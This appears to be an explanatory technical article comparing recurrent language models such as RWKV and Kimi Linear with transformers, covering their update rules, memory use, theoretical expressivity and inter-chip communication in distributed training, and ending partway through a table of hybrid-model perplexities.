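# Recurrent language models as alternatives to transformers: training with less communication, running on local machines, and monitoring

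## Recurrent models, transformers and the data that chips exchange in training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and average about four characters in English. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then transforms the vectors, and the last layer outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Training sets the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in its layers. It runs text through the network, measures the error in the predictions, and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would reduce the error. The gradient, a list of one number per parameter, gives these directions.

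Most large language models today are transformers, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Transformers replaced the older recurrent models within a few years, but recurrent models have since come back in a changed form. It is disputed whether the new kind can replace transformers and whether it would change the hardware that large training runs need.

### Attention and state

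Recurrent models and transformers differ in the sequence-mixing part of each layer, which carries content from one token to another. The rest of the layer works on each token separately, mostly by multiplying its vector by large matrices of parameters.

A recurrent layer keeps a state, which is a fixed-size set of numbers. For each token, the layer computes a new state from the previous state and the current token: h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t), where h_t is the state after token t and x_t is that token's vector. Anything the model retains from the text so far has to fit in h_t.

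A transformer instead uses attention, as defined in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, to score how well they match. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, side by side, each on its own slice of the vector.

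Attention gives every token direct access to every earlier one by comparing all pairs of positions, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. When the model writes text, it applies each new token's query to the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The program keeps those keys and values in memory in the KV cache, which grows with every token, whereas a recurrent model stores only its state.

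### Why the older recurrent networks lost

The leading recurrent design before 2017 was the LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997. It controls its state with gates, one of which, the forget gate, is computed as f_t = σ(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b). Here W, U and b are parameters and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. During training the whole text is available, so a chip can compute W x_t for all tokens at once. It cannot do the same for U h_(t-1), because h_(t-1) is not available until the layer has processed the previous token. Because σ applies to the whole sum, the two terms cannot be separated algebraically. *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) gives this dependence on earlier steps as the reason that typical recurrent networks are hard to compute in parallel.

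A text of 1,024 tokens therefore takes 1,024 steps in order, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient, goes through the same steps in reverse. Most training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once. A chain of small dependent steps leaves most of that capacity idle. Processing many texts side by side can fill the chip, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that memory limits how many can be processed together when the texts are long. In their comparison, the number of sequential steps is proportional to the text's length for a recurrent layer and constant for an attention layer. Their transformer set a single-model record in English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs, using a small fraction of the computation needed to train the best earlier models.

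Transformers had an advantage over recurrent models beyond training speed. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained both LSTMs and transformers and found that the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text about as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens. This looks like a memory problem, which faster training alone would not obviously fix.

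More recent work reopens the question of how much each cause mattered. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) train LSTMs in parallel. They treat the states of all L tokens as the unknowns in a system of L equations, guess a solution, and improve it by Newton's method, which replaces the nonlinear equations with linear approximations and solves those. Each approximate system is a linear recurrence, which a chip can solve in about log₂ L parallel steps. Three rounds were enough for the networks they tried. They trained models of 7 billion parameters this way, and their LSTM variant reached a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for a transformer of similar size (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better).

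So the sequential bottleneck was a large part of what held LSTMs back. But the comparison does not fully vindicate the original design, because Danieli and colleagues changed it. They kept only the diagonal entries of the LSTM's internal matrices to make the computation manageable, and they added components from Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) also notes that a faster procedure leaves an LSTM's other weaknesses in place, because it reproduces exactly what the slow one would have computed.

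### One layer computed in two ways

Most of the new recurrent models instead avoid the problem by changing the recurrence. The idea goes back to *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020), which starts from attention.

In ordinary attention the weight on an earlier token i depends on exp(k_i · q_t), where k_i is that token's key and q_t the current query. The exponential ties the two together, so the layer has to go back to every key whenever a new query comes along. Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced it with a plain dot product of transformed keys and queries. A dot product can be regrouped: the query comes out of the sum, and what remains is a running total that involves only keys and values. Layers of this family are known as linear attention. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, give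 the simplest version, which drops the transformation and the normalising denominator:

S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

o_t = S_t q_t

The term v_t k_t^T is the outer product of the value and the key, a matrix containing the product of each entry of the value with each entry of the key. The state S_t is the sum of these matrices up to step t. Multiplying S_t by a query gives the sum of the values so far, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query.

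For example, suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value (3, 5), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (2, 7). The state after both is a matrix with rows (3, 2) and (5, 7). A query of (1, 0) returns the first value, (3, 5). If a third token then has key (1, 0) and value (1, 1), the same query returns (4, 6), the sum of the first and third values, which the layer cannot separate. Only d keys of length d can be distinct enough to avoid this mixing, so it must occur in a long text. *Log-Linear Attention* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the fixed-size state a "fundamental limitation" of these models. Later designs reduce this limitation with better update rules. RWKV, an open-source family of recurrent language models, lets old content decay, for instance.

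For training, the useful property of the update is that S_t passes through no squashing function on its way to S_(t+1). It is only a sum, and one can add up a sum in any order. Stack the queries, keys and values of all L tokens into matrices Q, K and V, and the outputs for the entire text are

O = (Q K^T ⊙ M) V

where M is a grid of ones and zeros that blanks out, for each token, everything after it, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is the parallel form. It gives the same outputs as the token-by-token update, which is the recurrent form, and it consists of a few large matrix multiplications of the sort GPUs do best.

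In the parallel form, computing Q K^T again compares all pairs of tokens, so the amount of computation grows as L²d + Ld², compared with Ld² for the recurrent form. In practice, programs therefore cut the text into chunks of 64 or 128 tokens, apply the parallel form inside each chunk, and pass the state from one chunk to the next. A text of 4,096 tokens in chunks of 64 then takes 64 sequential steps, where an LSTM would take 4,096.

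When the model writes text, each token it produces becomes its next input, so no architecture can process later tokens in advance. To generate text, the program switches to the recurrent form, which updates S once per token. Each update takes the same amount of computation at the hundred-thousandth token as at the tenth.

All this concerns the order of calculations, and a single chip can run either form by itself. How much data several chips must send one another is a separate question, and discussing it requires sizes.

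### An example model

Examples throughout use a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 (the number of entries in each token's vector), recurrent heads of size 64, and 2 bytes per number. These dimensions are realistic. The RWKV model of about 7 billion parameters that Peng and colleagues released in 2023 has the same number of layers and the same width. For transformers, the rule of thumb in Kaplan and colleagues, 12 × layers × width², gives 6.4 billion parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

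A width of 4,096 gives 64 heads of size 64, and each head keeps a state of 64 × 64 numbers. The table also shows the KV cache of a transformer with the same shape, and the activations (the vectors that pass through the network) for a batch of 32 texts of 1,024 tokens each, or 32,768 tokens in total.

| Quantity | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, or one full gradient | 7 billion × 2 bytes | 14 GB |
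| One token's vector between layers | 4,096 × 2 bytes | 8.2 KB |
| Activations of the batch at one layer | 32,768 × 8.2 KB | 268 MB |
| Recurrent state, one layer | 64 × 64 × 64 × 2 bytes | 0.52 MB |
| Recurrent state, all layers | 32 × 0.52 MB | 16.8 MB |
| KV cache, all layers, per token of text | 2 × 4,096 × 32 × 2 bytes | 0.52 MB |

The whole recurrent state takes up as much memory as the KV cache of 32 tokens. After 100,000 tokens, the cache would take up about 52 GB, while the state would still take up 16.8 MB. Many transformers let several heads share keys and values, which reduces the cache's size per token, but the cache still grows with the text.

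### What chips send one another

Training a model of this size on one chip is impractical. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Life of a Token* that training takes four to ten times as much memory as the parameters alone, or 56 to 140 GB here. Time is the harder constraint. In *The RWKV language model*, johanwind (2023), a contributor to the project, estimates that the 14-billion-parameter RWKV model took about 140,000 chip-hours to train, or 16 years on a single GPU. The project used 64 GPUs for three months.

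Nearly all the work of training is matrix multiplication. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide it among chips. The chips can split one multiplication, by tokens or by the dimensions of the matrix, or they can take different multiplications, from successive layers or from parallel branches of the same layer. A fifth method splits a single text. Each method sends a different kind of data over the interconnect, the fast links between chips in a data centre.

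**Gradients (data parallelism).** Every chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and works on different texts. Each copy computes its own gradient, and all copies must apply the same average before they continue, or their parameters would diverge. The chips usually form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it. With p copies, each one sends 2(p-1)/p times the gradient's size, so with eight copies of the example model each sends 24.5 GB. This happens once per update of the parameters, however many tokens went into the update, and would take nearly 20 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits per second. Avesani and colleagues measured the effect on links of that speed with GPT-2, a model more than fifty times smaller. Averaging gradients took 15% of each step with two machines and about 24% with seven. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo reduce this traffic by letting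 the copies train separately for many steps before they combine their changes.

**Activations within a layer (tensor parallelism).** The chips split the matrices of a single layer among themselves. Each chip computes a partial result for every token, and the chips must add these results together before the calculation can continue. A transformer typically needs two of these exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each over the activations of the full batch. The example model needs 4 × 32 = 128 exchanges of 268 MB for one batch, or 34 GB before the overhead of the ring. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) counts six exchanges per layer, because programs often save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later. The frequency of these exchanges is a bigger problem than their volume. In Avesani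 and colleagues' GPT-2 example, the chips must exchange data every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass, and they can do little until each exchange finishes. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where the links are fastest.

**Activations between layers (pipeline parallelism).** Each chip processes a run of consecutive layers, say four of the 32, and passes its output to the chip with the next four. Each boundary between chips carries 268 MB of activations forward and the same amount of gradients back. Eight chips have seven boundaries, so the batch generates about 3.8 GB of traffic, roughly a ninth of what tensor parallelism produces with the same number of chips. Each chip exchanges data only with its neighbours, which makes the method more tolerant of slower links. However, the last chip is idle until the earlier layers are finished. Splitting the batch into smaller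 portions and sending them through the pipeline in succession reduces the idle time without changing the total traffic.

**Tokens sent to experts (expert parallelism).** Some models replace the feed-forward part of a layer, the block of large matrices that treats each token separately, with a collection of smaller networks called experts. A router picks one or a few experts for each token, so the model can have many more parameters without more computation per token. Engineers spread the experts over many chips, which means each token's vector has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts and the results sent back. The example model has no experts. If it had them on eight chips, with one expert per token, an even spread and a separate batch on each chip, each chip would send 235 MB four times per layer, or 30 GB over 32 layers. The traffic between chips also depends on the text, because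 the router may send many tokens to one chip and few to another.

**Parts of a long text (sequence parallelism).** When a text is too long for one chip's memory, it can be split across several chips. Sequence parallelism here always means this splitting, though *BASP* (2026) explains that engineers also use the term for a refinement of tensor parallelism and call splitting the text context parallelism. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe splitting the text as data parallelism with some extra communication in the attention layers. A token on the last chip must attend to tokens on all the others, so keys and values, or equivalent data, have to move between chips. A linear-attention layer needs less data from other chips. *Linear Attention Sequence Parallelism* (2024) places successive chunks of a text on different devices, and each chunk needs only the accumulated state from the chunks before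 it. In the example model, that state is 0.52 MB per layer whether the earlier text had a thousand tokens or a million.

Large runs combine several of these methods, as a rule with tensor parallelism inside servers and pipeline or data parallelism between them.

### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of recurrent models tend to conflate three claims. One, about quality, is that a recurrent model does as well as a transformer of the same size with the same amount of training. Peng and colleagues claimed this for RWKV up to 14 billion parameters. Benchmarks can test this claim, but the results don't affect how chips are linked.

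Another claim is that recurrent models need less traffic between chips during training, perhaps so little that they could do without a data centre's interconnect. The new recurrent models can train in parallel where LSTMs could not, which is easily confused with needing less traffic. As johanwind puts it, parallel training means that RWKV trains like a transformer, which if anything suggests similar traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their accounting to hold for RWKV and Mamba too, because matrix multiplications in linear layers dominate the computation there. The claim has to be checked separately for each flow of data between chips, and any saving that comes from the training method, as with DiLoCo, must be credited to that method and not to the recurrent architecture.

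The last claim is that large training runs would become harder to monitor. It depends on the claim about traffic, or some substitute for it, and on a premise about how governments or other overseers would detect such runs. If they look for large clusters of tightly linked chips, a way of training over slow links would matter to them even if every model trained that way were a transformer.

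## The view that recurrent models can replace transformers

The RWKV project holds that a language model can work without attention. Its website describes the models as "100% attention-free" and as combining the best of recurrent networks and transformers. Bo Peng, a developer who publishes code as BlinkDL, released the first version in August 2021. Volunteers joined the project on the chat platform Discord, and it now belongs to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software.

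### The project's case

Eugene Cheah, a software entrepreneur in Singapore and one of RWKV's main advocates, said in a 2023 podcast interview that he came to it through a practical problem at his company, which tests websites automatically. Its customers wanted a model that could search a whole page for the fault. The code of one page from a large online shop could run to over a million tokens, when models typically accepted about 4,000. Because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, Cheah concluded that transformers as they stood would never reach 10 million tokens. He accepted that, in exchange for constant computation per token, a recurrent model has a limited "perfect memory", beyond which it starts to discard information.

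Supporters also argue that recurrent models would let more people use language models. Cheah said the long-term goal was a model for everyone, and "everyone does not mean USA, it means the world". On its development blog, RWKV (2024) likewise promises open models for people regardless of nationality, language or economic status. A model whose memory use stays low and fixed can run on an ordinary computer, so its users don't need a data centre or a subscription to one. In *What's Next After Transformers*, Chen (2024) reports Cheah's estimate that RWKV is 10 to 100 times cheaper to run than a transformer, with the largest savings on long texts. Chen, an investor, interviewed him as the founder of Recursal AI, a company that sells RWKV to businesses.

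Supporters credit the architecture with some strengths that come from the training data. Chen attributes RWKV's strength in languages other than English partly to the way it processes text in sequence. Cheah says in the podcast that developers of other open models left out foreign-language text because it lowered scores on English tests, while RWKV's developers included it because users asked for it. A transformer trained on the same mixture should also improve in those languages.

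The project claims that its models match transformers in quality. The blog attributed the remaining gap between RWKV-6 and modern transformers to the number of training tokens, and expressed hope that RWKV-7 would match transformers trained on the same number. Three months later, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, reported English scores level with those of Qwen2.5-3B, a transformer trained on more than three times as many tokens. Whether that comparison holds depends on the benchmarks. It took the project four published versions to reach the RWKV-7 design.

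### From RWKV-4 to RWKV-6

The letters stand for receptance, weight, key and value. Receptance does the job of the query in attention, and the weight is a rate of decay. Peng started from Apple's attention-free transformer, which drops the comparison of queries with keys and instead learns a number for every pair of positions, to set how much a token at one position counts at the other. RWKV-4, the version that Peng and colleagues published in 2023, replaces all those numbers with one decay rate w per channel, a channel being one entry of the token's vector. Each channel keeps two running sums:

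s_t = e^(−w) s_(t−1) + e^(k_t) v_t

n_t = e^(−w) n_(t−1) + e^(k_t)

The layer's output is essentially s_t / n_t, an average of past values that gives more weight to recent tokens and tokens with large keys. The current token gets a separate bonus. If e^(−w) is 0.9 in some channel, a token's weight falls to about a third of its original value after ten steps. If it is 0.999, the token keeps 99% of its weight after ten steps, so some channels can track the recent past and others the distant past.

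This recurrence avoids the LSTM's bottleneck because its large matrices all act on the tokens' vectors, not on the state. Updating the state takes only one multiplication and one addition per channel and token. RWKV-4's training program still computed these updates in token order, but it processed all channels and all texts in the batch in parallel, and the updates took little computation compared with the matrix multiplications.

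RWKV-4 also mixes each token's vector with the one before it, in proportions learned for each channel. This "token shift" lets one layer learn a pattern that usually takes two attention layers. For example, when the layer processes "Lovelace" in "Ada Lovelace", it can form the key from the previous token and the value from the current one. This stores "Lovelace" under "Ada", so the layer can retrieve it when "Ada" next appears.

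Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fell behind transformers later in a text, and doubts remained about whether any recurrent model would keep improving with size. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained 45 RWKV-4 models of different sizes on different amounts of data. The error fell with computation along the same kind of curve as for transformers. A straight line on logarithmic axes fitted the best models almost perfectly (r² = 0.994), and it still fitted well when extended to ten times as much computation (r² = 0.875).

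RWKV-4's weakness was its small state. According to the history on RWKV's wiki, Peng was looking for the best performance from the smallest state. RWKV-4 stores three numbers per channel for these sums, one of them to prevent overflow, which takes 0.79 MB across all layers of the example model. RWKV-5 replaced the sums with the matrix-valued state of linear attention, in heads of 64 × 64 numbers, which raises the total to 16.8 MB. It also dropped the denominator n_t and normalises the output instead.

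RWKV-5's decay rates are parameters that stay fixed after training, so its state fades at the same speed for any text. RWKV-6 computes the rates for each token from that token and the one before it, so the model can keep its state through a digression and let it fade after a change of subject. In the table, diag(w) is a matrix with the entries of w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying S by it scales each column separately.

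| Version | Paper | State update | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 | 2023 | s_t = e^(−w) s_(t−1) + e^(k_t) v_t | Fixed decay in each channel |
| RWKV-5 | 2024 | S_t = S_(t−1) diag(w) + v_t k_t^T | A matrix as the state |
| RWKV-6 | 2024 | S_t = S_(t−1) diag(w_t) + v_t k_t^T | Decay that depends on the text |
| RWKV-7 | 2025 | S_t = S_(t−1) (diag(w_t) − κ̂_t (a_t ⊙ κ̂_t)^T) + v_t k̃_t^T | Removal of what a particular key holds |

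### The delta rule

Decay only partly solves the problem of a crowded state, because it makes room by weakening everything in a column, whether or not the content is out of date. In the RWKV-7 paper, Peng and colleagues call it "a blunt tool" because it cannot remove just the value stored under one key. It also did not keep RWKV-6's state within bounds, and some entries grew into the thousands.

Suppose a state holds the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under the key (0, 1). Because the values are single numbers, the state is the row (3, 7). The text then changes the first value to 5, for example because a price has gone up or a variable in a program has a new value. Plain linear attention adds 5 to the stored 3, so a query for the first key returns 8 instead of 5. With a decay of 0.9, the query returns 0.9 × 3 + 5 = 7.7, and the second value drops to 6.3 even though the text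 did not change it.

Before writing to the state, the delta rule uses the new key to look up the old value. If the old value is 3 and the new value is 5, it adds only the error, 5 − 3 = 2.

| Update | Value under the first key | Value under the second key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 8 | 7 |
| Decay of 0.9, then addition | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Delta rule | 5 | 7 |

In symbols, with a step size a between 0 and 1,

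S_t = S_(t−1) − a (S_(t−1) k_t − v_t) k_t^T = S_(t−1) (I − a k_t k_t^T) + a v_t k_t^T

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The example has a = 1. With a = 0.5 the layer would remove half of the 3 and add half of the 5, and the query would return 4.

The delta rule dates from 1960, when Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff used it to train simple circuits. If the state S is a small model that should map the key k_t to the value v_t, its squared-error loss is ½‖S k_t − v_t‖². The gradient of that loss with respect to S is (S k_t − v_t) k_t^T, so the delta rule is one step of gradient descent with learning rate a. A layer that uses this rule keeps training its state as it processes text, even after the model's parameters are fixed. DeltaNet applied the rule to linear attention in 2021, and the 2024 method of Yang and colleagues made it practical to train in parallel.

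This clean result depends on the two keys being perpendicular. Suppose the state holds only the 3 under (1, 0), and the layer writes 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with it. The new key then returns exactly 5, but the old one returns 4.92 instead of 3. Plain addition would have done worse, returning 6.8 for the new key and 6 for the old one. The delta rule makes better use of a fixed number of slots but doesn't add any.

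### RWKV-7's update, term by term

RWKV-7 extends the delta rule. Its update, from the table above, is

S_t = S_(t−1) (diag(w_t) − κ̂_t (a_t ⊙ κ̂_t)^T) + v_t k̃_t^T

The **decay** term, w_t, gives each column of the state its own decay factor, which the layer computes from the text, as in RWKV-6. Gated DeltaNet, a related design, uses one factor for a whole head, which is faster to compute, but Peng and colleagues found that separate factors reduce the model's error enough to justify the extra computation. They keep every factor above 0.545 for numerical stability, so decay can erase at most 45.5% of a column in one step. The removal term handles any further erasure.

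**Removal key, κ̂_t.** The product S_(t−1) κ̂_t is the value the state currently holds under this key, and the update subtracts some or all of it. The layer scales κ̂_t to length one because the key appears twice in the subtracted term, so a key of length two would remove four times as much as intended.

The **learning rate**, a_t, is a single number in the original delta rule. Here it is a vector with one entry between 0 and 1 for each column of the state. The amount subtracted from column j is S_(t−1) κ̂_t times the jth entries of a_t and κ̂_t, so little is removed from a column whose entry in a_t is near zero, even when the removal key overlaps with it. The vector depends on the current token, so a model can learn to overwrite strongly after "the new price is" and leave the state unchanged at a comma.

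The **replacement key**, k̃_t, is the key under which the layer stores the new value v_t. It can differ from the removal key. Both derive from the same vector k_t, but each has its own learned multipliers for the channels. In the example, a removal key of (1, 0) and a replacement key of (0, 1) would clear the first slot and put the new value in the second in one step. Another learned parameter sets, for each channel, whether the amount added depends on the learning rate. Early drafts of RWKV-7 tied the amount added to the amount removed, to stop the state from growing. The model performed better when the two amounts could vary independently, and the state's entries stayed small anyway.

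The layer produces its output by multiplying the state by the receptance and normalising the result for each head. In RWKV-6, the proportions in the token shift depended on the text. Peng and colleagues removed this dependence because the gain in accuracy did not justify the slower training.

Training can still run in parallel because the matrix in brackets depends on the current token but not on the state, so the update remains linear in S. The state after t tokens is a sum of the terms v_i k̃_i^T, each multiplied by the matrices of all later tokens, and a program can compute those products in chunks. It never has to store the matrices in full, since a few vectors of length 64 determine each one.

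### What it means to recognise all regular languages

The project's boldest theoretical claim is that RWKV-7 can solve problems that transformers cannot. The claim concerns regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It updates its state as it reads each symbol, then accepts or rejects the string based on its final state. It needs two states to check whether a string contains an even number of ones. Tracking five cups while someone swaps them in pairs takes 120 states, one for each possible order.

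Complexity theory places transformers with a fixed number of layers in the class TC⁰, which contains problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The cups problem is among the hardest in the class NC¹, where the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. NC¹ is widely conjectured to be larger than TC⁰. If it is, no transformer of fixed depth can follow the cups through arbitrarily many swaps and give the final order straight away. Recurrent models that rely on decay alone, such as RWKV-6 and Mamba, are also in TC⁰. This is because their updates scale columns, and scaling by 0.9 and then by 0.5 has the same effect as the reverse order, whereas the order of two swaps matters.

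RWKV-7's removal term can perform a swap. Suppose the state is again (3, 7), the removal key is (1, −1)/√2, there is no decay, the learning rate is one, and the update subtracts twice the usual amount. The value under this key is (3 − 7)/√2. Twice that value times the key is (−4, 4), and subtracting this from (3, 7) gives (7, 3). With one such step per token, a single layer can track the five cups through a text of any length.

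The doubling matters because the trained models subtract the usual amount only once. Peng and colleagues work around this by halving the whole matrix, including the decay. The state then shrinks by half at every step, but its proportions stay right, and the normalisation restores the scale. However, this requires a decay factor of 0.5, and the released models never go below 0.545. At 0.545, the step turns (3, 7) into about (3.6, 1.8), whereas an exact halved swap gives (3.5, 1.5), and such errors add up over many swaps. The theorem therefore holds for a slightly more permissive design than the one Peng and colleagues trained. They kept to the narrower range because the wider one made training unstable. For experiments with the board game Othello, they tried a variant, RWKV-7a, that allows the full range.

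The general result, that four layers are enough for any regular language, has a larger limitation, which is that the width of those layers grows with the number of symbols and conditions. One step of an automaton with n conditions can rearrange all of them, while a head can make only one swap or copy per token, so the proof spreads the changes over several tokens. The first three layers use the last 2n tokens to look up a sequence of n simple steps with the same overall effect as a block of n tokens. The fourth layer carries out these steps one at a time. The table needs an entry for every possible run of 2n tokens. With five conditions, that is 1,024 entries for two symbols and about 140 trillion for 26.

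Peng and colleagues also tested whether training finds such solutions. They gave models sequences of elements from mathematical groups, including one as hard as the cups problem, and had them output the running product at each step. They recorded how many layers each architecture needed to exceed 95% accuracy. RWKV-7 needed fewer than transformers, Mamba and S4 (an older recurrent design), and slightly more than classical recurrent networks. They note that classical networks can recognise any regular language with one layer. In this respect RWKV-7 recovers an ability that the old designs had and that was lost in linear attention to allow parallel training.

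The result is relevant to language tasks where a text describes a series of changes and the answer depends on all of them, such as tracking the variables in a program, the pieces on a board, or who has the keys after several people have passed them on. A transformer cannot revise a cache entry after writing it, but RWKV-7 can rewrite its state at each token. Its authors compare this state to an internal scratchpad.

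But the limit on transformers applies only when they must answer at once. A model that writes out intermediate steps can record the order of the cups after each swap and use it to work out the next, and reasoning models routinely work this way. Peng and colleagues accept this and object only that it takes extra tokens. The limit also concerns texts of unbounded length. A transformer with enough layers can handle a dozen swaps, and few documents require tracking more than that without intermediate steps.

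A theorem about regular languages does not address the weakness that critics of purely recurrent models usually raise, which is their limited ability to recall earlier text. Regular languages are by definition the problems that a fixed amount of memory can solve. Repeating a text of any length word for word is not among them, because the memory required grows with the text. A transformer can do this because attention gives it access to the earlier tokens, which a model with only a fixed state lacks. In the RWKV-7 paper's recall test, a small two-layer RWKV-7 model with a state of 8,192 numbers had to remember 256 key-value pairs and got 73% of them right.

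The problem also appears in practice. Chen lists long-distance retrieval and sensitivity to prompt order among RWKV's difficulties. Peng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that RWKV-4's results depended heavily on how they arranged the prompt. The cause is plausibly the same. If the question comes after the document, a recurrent model has to discard parts of the document before it processes the question, so it may lose details needed for the answer.

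### After RWKV-7

RWKV-7 was still the latest complete version in August 2026, when the project's website listed its weights as the newest. The wiki describes a follow-up series, RWKV7-G1, which has the same architecture and further training for reasoning, mathematics and code, and a successor, RWKV-8 "Heron", which the project has announced one feature at a time.

RWKV presented the first feature, DeepEmbed, in May 2025. Each layer gets a table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. When processing a token, the layer multiplies the output of its feed-forward part, entry by entry, by that token's vector. With the project's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, these tables would add 8.6 billion parameters to the example model and more than double its size. But each token needs only one 8.2 KB row per layer, so the tables can stay in ordinary memory or on a disk. Like experts, DeepEmbed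 is meant to give a model more knowledge for the same computation. It doesn't depend on recurrence, so a transformer could use it too.

ROSA, short for RWKV Online Suffix Automaton, is another of the project's ideas and departs further from the original principle. It indexes the preceding text so that a program can find earlier places where the latest tokens occurred. The index compensates for the fixed state's weak recall by adding a memory that grows with the text, though this memory is much less demanding than a KV cache because an ordinary processor can search it. *ROSA-Tuning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs ROSA, which came from an attention-free project, alongside the standard attention of pretrained models to help them with long texts.

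### Training cost and the interconnect

The project's efficiency claims are mostly about running a model, and its own figures show a smaller advantage in training. In 2023 Peng and colleagues estimated that training RWKV-4 takes six operations per parameter per token, and noted that this is also the standard formula for transformers. The formula leaves out attention, in which a transformer compares all pairs of tokens. For a text of T tokens, attention takes about T / (12 × width) times as much computation as the matrix multiplications. For the example model, that is an extra 8% at 4,096 tokens, the length on which the project trained RWKV-7, and it would reach 100% only at about 49,000 tokens. RWKV avoids this extra computation, but part of the saving goes into updating its state.

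On one H100 GPU with texts of 16,000 tokens, the forward and backward passes of RWKV-7's sequence-mixing step together took 33.7 milliseconds, about as long as the forward pass alone of a highly optimised attention program. This speed advantage disappears for short texts. RWKV-7 also needs more memory for this step during training, because it stores 18 large arrays where attention stores 10.

The savings just described are in arithmetic within a chip, so they do not show that recurrent models can be trained without a fast interconnect. Chen uses "decentralizing AI" to mean that companies could run models on their own premises, and reports in the same article that Cheah is raising money for the computing power that larger training runs need. The RWKV-7 models were trained on up to twelve servers at a time, each with eight H800 GPUs. Peng and colleagues name the shortage of such hardware as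 a limitation. For future runs, they are considering techniques from DeepSeek-V3, a large transformer, including a form of pipeline parallelism, which they had not used before.

The wiki's one claim about traffic between chips is that the DeepEmbed lookup tables need not add to the exchange of gradients between copies of the model, because each chip can hold part of the tables. Splitting the tables would not reduce the traffic for the rest of the model. A recurrent model with 2.9 billion parameters has a gradient of 5.9 GB at two bytes per number, the same size as that of a transformer with as many parameters.

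## The view that recurrent layers work best with some attention kept

Developers of hybrid models use recurrent layers for most of the processing because these layers need little compute and memory. They keep a few attention layers because a recurrent layer's fixed state loses detail, while attention can retrieve an exact name or number from far back in the text. The KV cache grows only in the attention layers. If the example model had 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, its cache at 100,000 tokens would shrink from 52 GB to 13 GB, and the recurrent layers would add a state of 12.6 MB.

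Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has taken this design furthest. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the hybrid the company built to test the design. They argue that weak retrieval and copying have kept purely linear attention out of large commercial models, which must work through long code repositories and use tools reliably. They also concede that earlier hybrids were often small or had not been compared with full attention on a wide enough range of tests.

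### Kimi Delta Attention

The recurrent layers in Kimi Linear use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which combines the delta rule with a separate rate of forgetting for each channel of the key. In the notation used for RWKV, the update is

S_t = S_(t−1) diag(α_t) (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

The layer uses the current token to compute a vector α_t and a single number β_t, with all values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each column of the state by that column's entry in α_t, then applies the delta rule to the result, with β_t as the step size.

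Suppose a state holds the values 3, 7 and 4 under three perpendicular keys. The text then changes the first value to 5 and makes the second irrelevant, while the third still matters. With α_t = (1, 0.1, 1) and β_t = 1, KDA turns (3, 7, 4) into (5, 0.7, 4). Gated DeltaNet has only one factor per head. A factor of 0.1 would also shrink the third value to 0.4, and a factor of 1 would leave the second value at 7.

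KDA's update is similar to RWKV-7's but more restricted. It removes and writes under the same key, and its β_t is a single number, whereas RWKV-7 uses a vector. These restrictions let the program skip several matrix multiplications in each chunk. According to codepointer's technical blog post *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, this makes the operation about twice as fast as the general form.

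Zhang and colleagues first tested KDA in two-layer models on three artificial tasks: reversing a random sequence, recalling the values stored under given keys, and tracking the contents of 64 stacks. KDA had the highest accuracy as sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba-2, which forgets but has no delta rule, failed all three tasks. A better update rule therefore makes a fixed-size state more useful, but the developers still considered long-distance retrieval the main weakness and added attention to address it.

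The attention layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced. MLA stores one compressed vector per token and rebuilds the keys and values of all heads from it. Transformers usually add a signal for each token's position, because attention by itself ignores word order. Kimi Linear omits this signal from its attention layers and relies on the KDA layers for word order, since their state depends on the order of the tokens.

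To choose the proportions, Zhang and colleagues trained small 16-layer models, each with the same amount of computation, and measured their perplexity on text unlike the training data.

| KDA layers per attention layer | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0 (attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

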